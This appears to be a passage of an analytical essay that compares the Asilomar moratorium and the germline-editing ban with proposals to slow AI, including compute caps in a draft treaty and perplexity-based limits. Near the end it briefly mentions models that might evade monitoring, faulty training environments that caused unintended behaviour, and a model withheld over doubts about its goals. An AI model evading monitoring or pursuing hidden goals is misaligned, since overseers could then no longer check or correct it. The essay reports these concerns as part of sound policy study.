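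Much of the organised opposition comes from groups representing scientists and companies that develop genetic therapies changing only a patient's own cells. In May 2025 ISCT and two other bodies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call in November in response to the new companies (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). These groups know the risks well, but they also have a commercial reason to fear a scandal over edited babies.

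National rules have changed less than the companies' ambitions. China's ethics guidelines of July 2024 still forbid clinical research on heritable editing, although Zou and colleagues find their tone more supportive of innovation than before. South Africa's guidelines, issued that May, have a more encouraging tone than other countries'. In the United States, observers told NPR that the Trump administration's enthusiasm for deregulation and fertility treatment might lead to looser rules, and Manhattan Genomics campaigned to revise the FDA rider. International oversight remains weak. The World Health Organization published a governance framework in 2021 and was supposed to review it within three years, but had published no assessment by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*.

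In May, Tie told the Guardian, "There is no way to stop this" (Kleeman, 2026). Russell had used germline editing as a counterexample to the same claim about AI research. So far the evidence is against Tie, since no company has announced a pregnancy. But the companies are young, and the ban has never before been under pressure from investors who expect a return.

### Was there much to give up?

Restraint is easy when a technique is dangerous and few people need it, as was the case with germline editing. CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place or delete part of it, and it often edits some cells of an embryo and not others. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it cannot tell whether the remaining cells have these errors.

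Medical demand is also small. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can use IVF, have the embryos tested and implant a healthy one. Editing would help mainly when every embryo is bound to inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that this applies to fewer than a dozen American births a year, and probably fewer still. As many as 200 couples in India may be in this position because of the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa because of sickle cell disease. The groups that called for a moratorium in 2025 also cited the small number of uses and the rapid progress of alternative therapies (ISCT 2025).

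This objection is largely right about the period Russell was describing, but it does not explain why Rebrikov waited for permission and He did not, when both wanted to proceed. The ban also had a drawback, because the FDA rider blocks mitochondrial replacement, as Walters and colleagues point out. This treatment combines a woman's nuclear DNA with a donor's healthy mitochondria so that she does not pass on mitochondrial disease. British regulators oversee it, but American patients cannot have it in the United States.

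Demand for enhancement would be the real test of the ban. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, a biologist and company co-founder, argued that editing embryos to prevent disease has little benefit because testing can already do that. He said nearly everyone in the room wanted a smarter baby. Experts doubt that editing could produce one, since intelligence depends on a great many genes as well as upbringing. If they are wrong, or enough parents believe they are, keeping the ban will mean refusing something many people want.

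### How much Asilomar had to do with it

The 1975 conference left human genetic engineering off its agenda, so the link Russell draws between Asilomar and the germline ban depends on the RAC, which took up the subject in the 1980s.

By 1982 most recombinant DNA research had proved safe and the RAC had less to do. A presidential commission suggested that the RAC could review experiments that put DNA into people. Such experiments were already controversial. In 1980 Martin Cline, a clinician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had given genetically modified cells to two patients abroad before the science was ready. Congress held three days of hearings in 1982, and in 1983 the activist Jeremy Rifkin published a letter against germline engineering signed by 51 religious leaders and theologians.

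Walters and colleagues write that the working group wanted a "safe haven" for treatments that would change only the patient's own cells. Refusing germline proposals helped reassure the public about those treatments. The RAC's offer to review the remaining experiments also headed off a new regulatory agency that several members of Congress wanted. This resembles Asilomar, where scientists accepted limits partly to keep control of their field. But in 1985 the RAC was responding to pressure from politicians and religious leaders, and it gave up a treatment that nobody could yet perform.

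The connection is weaker outside the United States. Britain controls embryo editing under a 1990 act on fertility treatment and embryo research, and China imprisoned He Jiankui under a law against practising medicine without a licence. Neither law was obviously influenced by Asilomar or the RAC.

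## Whether the precedents carry over to AI

In 2015 Grace studied Asilomar to find out whether people preparing for the dangers of AI were attempting something unrealistic. Grace checked whether the biologists' work had shared six features that made preparing for AI look unpromising, and found that it mostly had. Recombinant DNA was a new danger and hard to assess, a single mistake might have been too damaging to learn from, and most of the precautions had little use if the danger was not real. But many leading biologists were worried about recombinant DNA, whereas AI researchers seldom led the work on AI risk. The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could already do, while most people worried about AI were preparing for dangers at least fifteen years away.

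Both differences have since shrunk. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. So Asilomar is a closer match for AI now than when Grace compared them. But her six features mainly concern how hard it is to prepare for a danger, rather than whether people will give up profitable work.

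In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke looked for times when private actors had worked together to make a technology safer with little help from government. Out of 20 leads, he found six that resembled AI development and were documented well enough to study. The two most successful were Asilomar and the campaign by Leo Szilard and other physicists in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany. The others involved biology journals, synthetic biologists, manufacturers of synthetic DNA, and nanotechnology.

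Loke thinks efforts at restraint are more likely when the danger is obvious, the government might step in, the field is small, and eminent scientists and gatekeepers such as journals support them. In nanotechnology the danger was not obvious, and the effort failed. Four companies controlled 80 per cent of the synthetic DNA market, and large drug companies pressed them to screen orders and customers. Loke warns against generalising from so few cases, many of them in biotechnology. The two best cases are also weak evidence that people can give up a technology, because Szilard's group withheld results while nuclear research continued, and the biologists at Asilomar resumed their work.

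| | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Germline editing | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others identify the restricted work? | Yes, the moratorium covered two named classes of experiment | Yes, though a clinic could hide a pregnancy | Large training runs, yes; new ideas and small experiments, hardly |
| Who must agree, and who enforces? | A small field, which complied voluntarily; the NIH enforced later guidelines | Scientists and clinics worldwide; national authorities enforce | A few leading companies at first, then every country with enough chips; nobody yet enforces a general limit |
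| What does abstaining cost? | Seven months' delay and perhaps a discovery | Little for medicine so far; more if parents want enhancement | Revenue, investors and possibly military advantage |
| Can work continue safely? | Yes, the biologists believed, with containment | Yes in the laboratory, but nobody can contain an inherited change | Disputed |

### Recognising the forbidden work

In 2019, Russell knew of no plausible form for a rule to curtail AI research, partly because a person writing a dangerous training algorithm looks much like a person writing any other program. He also said that germline editing needs things that general-purpose AI does not, such as specialised equipment.

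That last difference no longer holds for the most capable models. Developers train them on thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors can count these chips and trace their sale, whereas ideas are harder to track because people can copy them and send them by email.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a draft treaty on this fact in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published Grace's study. Their treaty would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in total. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The prohibition would cover a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1,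 a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

To enforce the limit, governments would have to find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and then track new ones from the factory. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025. At the monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones.

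One objection to a limit on computing power is that nobody knows how much makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues admit this and set their limit low on purpose. A harder problem is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without telling anyone.

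For this reason the draft treaty also restricts research. It would prohibit work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance by gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers and running whistleblower programmes. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Developers could use only approved methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows, so an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

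These restrictions go well beyond either biological precedent. The 1974 moratorium deferred particular experiments, and most countries that forbid pregnancies from edited embryos do not ban laboratory research. Scher and colleagues instead use controls on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that their restrictions might have to be fairly broad within AI. A better training method for a narrow system may also improve a general one, and a small team could develop it without many chips.

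Critics may also fear that a government with the power to track chips and question researchers would abuse it. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power, but this argument will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence.

Russell's remark is therefore still largely right about research but out of date for large training runs, because a government could now write a rule for those that inspectors know how to apply. The limit on training may not stay workable for long, since Scher and colleagues say that new methods or a wider spread of chips could undermine it. They also say the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

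### Who has to agree, and who can enforce it

The biologists of 1974 worked in a small field. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, suspected that a voluntary consensus would be far harder to reach today because there are more scientists and competition is fiercer. Both Grace and Loke cite him. Loke accepts his point for AI researchers as a whole but points out that far fewer groups are trying to build AGI, so they might be able to agree.

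Such an agreement would not last long without other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next competitor might need a couple of years. The AI Futures Project, which proposed a delay until 2040, also wants a "verified slowdown" between the two countries, according to Axios.

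AI also has no equivalent of the NIH, which could withhold grants from biologists who ignored the guidelines. AI companies depend on investors, and a company that slows down risks losing them. The journals that helped organise the moratorium have little influence over a company that can release a model without publishing a paper. Governments that control the supply of chips could take on the NIH's role, because leading developers need those chips. This is the best reason to think that someone could enforce a limit on AI, but those governments would have to want one.

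Companies that try to agree among themselves may also face legal trouble. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies over their leaders' public support for slowing down. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit gives companies another reason to wait for a government to act.

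### What it costs to hold back

In an October report for NPR, *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, Fountain (2026) asked whether AI leaders could follow the biologists' example. Fountain called the AI leaders' situation a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Russell calls it a prisoner's dilemma.

The two descriptions call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by carrying on whatever its rivals do, so an agreement needs penalties. If every company would rather stop as long as the others stop, each one only needs proof that the others have stopped. Russell says that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis have said they would stop if everyone else did, which fits the second description. But such remarks are easy to make, and a company that secretly continued while its rivals waited could gain an enormous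 lead, so it would be safer to design an agreement for the prisoner's dilemma.

Neither biological case involved as much money as AI does. Berg missed out on a discovery because he paused his research, but the pause didn't bankrupt any companies. Germline editing came under serious commercial pressure only in 2025.

Berg thought commerce limited what others could learn from Asilomar. In 2008 he advised publicly funded scientists to work with the public on regulation as early as possible, warning that once company scientists dominated a field, "it will simply be too late" (quoted in Blue and Hogan, *Getting democracy wrong*, 2024). He helped organise a similar meeting on germline editing in 2015, with ethicists taking part, so he had not given up on the model. But companies already dominate the development of advanced AI, so by Berg's test it is too late for an AI Asilomar.

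Biotechnology companies complied well with the recombinant DNA guidelines, which counts against Berg's pessimism. Grace explains that they had strong incentives to comply and more money for safety than universities did. But the guidelines let them keep working. AI companies might also accept expensive precautions if they could keep working, but still resist an order to stop.

Military rivalry makes AI research even harder to restrain. Grace reports David Baltimore's view that natural organisms remain more promising as weapons than engineered ones, so armies may have lost little when biologists held back. Governments see AI differently. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that countries have "a growing stake" in developing the most capable systems.

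Noema's *The Humility Of Bioscientists* (2026) attributes the contrast to temperament, with cautious biologists on one side and AI "accelerationists" on the other. But there was also impatience and commercial interest around the 1975 conference, which makes this explanation less convincing. Differences in what people stood to lose explain the contrast better than temperament does.

### Working safely in the meantime

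At Asilomar, biologists avoided a choice between progress and safety by matching containment to risk. Altman and Brockman propose something similar for AI: evolving limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026).

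That is too harsh if the thresholds are real, but thresholds need a measure. The biologists sorted experiments by the source of the DNA and what they knew about it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested earlier in November that AI companies use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A perplexity of ten means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower perplexity is better. Each company could adopt "common limits" based partly on this number and promise not to cross one until it was better able to understand and monitor its models.

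Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures but objects that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, gives his figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

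Kaplan also argues that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. And if the limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan suggests that companies also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

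Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares models that anyone can download and estimates that, at a fixed perplexity, their ability rose about half as fast as that of the best such models overall. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the result also holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less, because companies would work harder on whatever it left unrestricted.

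Better measures would not settle whether the safeguards work. A biologist could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, though the bacteria proved hardier than expected. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can predict with any certainty how an AI model will act in situations unlike its training. They want AI development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control its use as well. Embryo researchers have an easier limit to respect, because an edited embryo cannot pass on the change unless someone implants it.

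So far the companies have practised much less restraint than they have proposed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their loss curves. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Disclosing this is a real sacrifice, but it does not restrain research. OpenAI came closer to restraint when it withheld a model over doubts about the model's goals. But that was one company's decision about one model, whereas in 1974 biologists in competing laboratories all deferred the same experiments.

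### Who has the right to decide

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar, where participants from companies and universities drew up 23 voluntary principles for AI. Blue and Hogan argue that these Asilomar AI Principles repeated the faults of the 1975 Asilomar conference. Experts with a stake in the technology again set the agenda, and the public could read the results but not shape them. The conference left out leading critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. Blue and Hogan also find many of the principles vague. One, for instance, calls for a "healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers but does not define "healthy".

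Blue and Hogan think the 2017 conference was in some respects worse than the 1975 one. Publicly funded scientists led the 1975 conference and discussed laboratory hazards they understood. They say the 2017 organisers had financial interests in AI and concentrated on speculative threats to humanity's survival. They attribute this focus to longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now, and say it drew attention away from existing harms such as surveillance and discrimination. They list Russell among the advisers to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2017 conference.

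Some of the people who created the Asilomar model had already accepted part of this criticism. Many of the 1975 organisers attended a meeting in 2000 on whether their approach still suited new technologies. Blue and Hogan report that the participants thought it no longer did, because opinion had become too polarised and commercial interests too strong. The participants also wanted to involve people other than scientists and developers.

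Berg and Baltimore offer a partial reply. They defended the 1975 agenda because they thought the conference succeeded by keeping to technical questions. That reasoning suits laboratory safety better than AI, where people disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. The Future of Life Institute gave a better answer in its 2025 call for a prohibition, which made strong public support a condition for lifting the ban, so developers could not settle the matter alone. Blue and Hogan's complaint about who decides still has force, but their complaint about speculative threats is weaker now that the heads of OpenAI are proposing limits on superintelligence.

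Under Pachocki's plan, the companies would set the limits and judge for themselves when they were ready to pass them, much as the biologists did in 1975. Hurlbut argues that such self-government can win public acquiescence for a while but has eventually led to "reactive distrust". The draft treaty would instead give these decisions to an executive council, made up at first of the United States and China. Other countries might join later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly.
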